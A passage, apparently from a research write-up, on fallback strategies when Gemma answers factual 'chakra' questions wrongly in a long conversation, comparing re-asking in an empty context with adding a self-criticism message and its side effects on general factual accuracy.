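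For factual questions, another fallback is to ask the question again in an empty context, where Gemma answered most of the chakra questions correctly. This works only if the question makes sense on its own, and the operator has to keep the new answer from being overridden once it is added to the old conversation.

Adding a corrective message keeps the conversation but may have side effects. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, self-criticism partly restored the factuality margin on the chakra questions but lowered it on general factual questions, 94.8% of which the model still answered correctly. A controller that used this margin as its signal could have started correcting answers that were already right.
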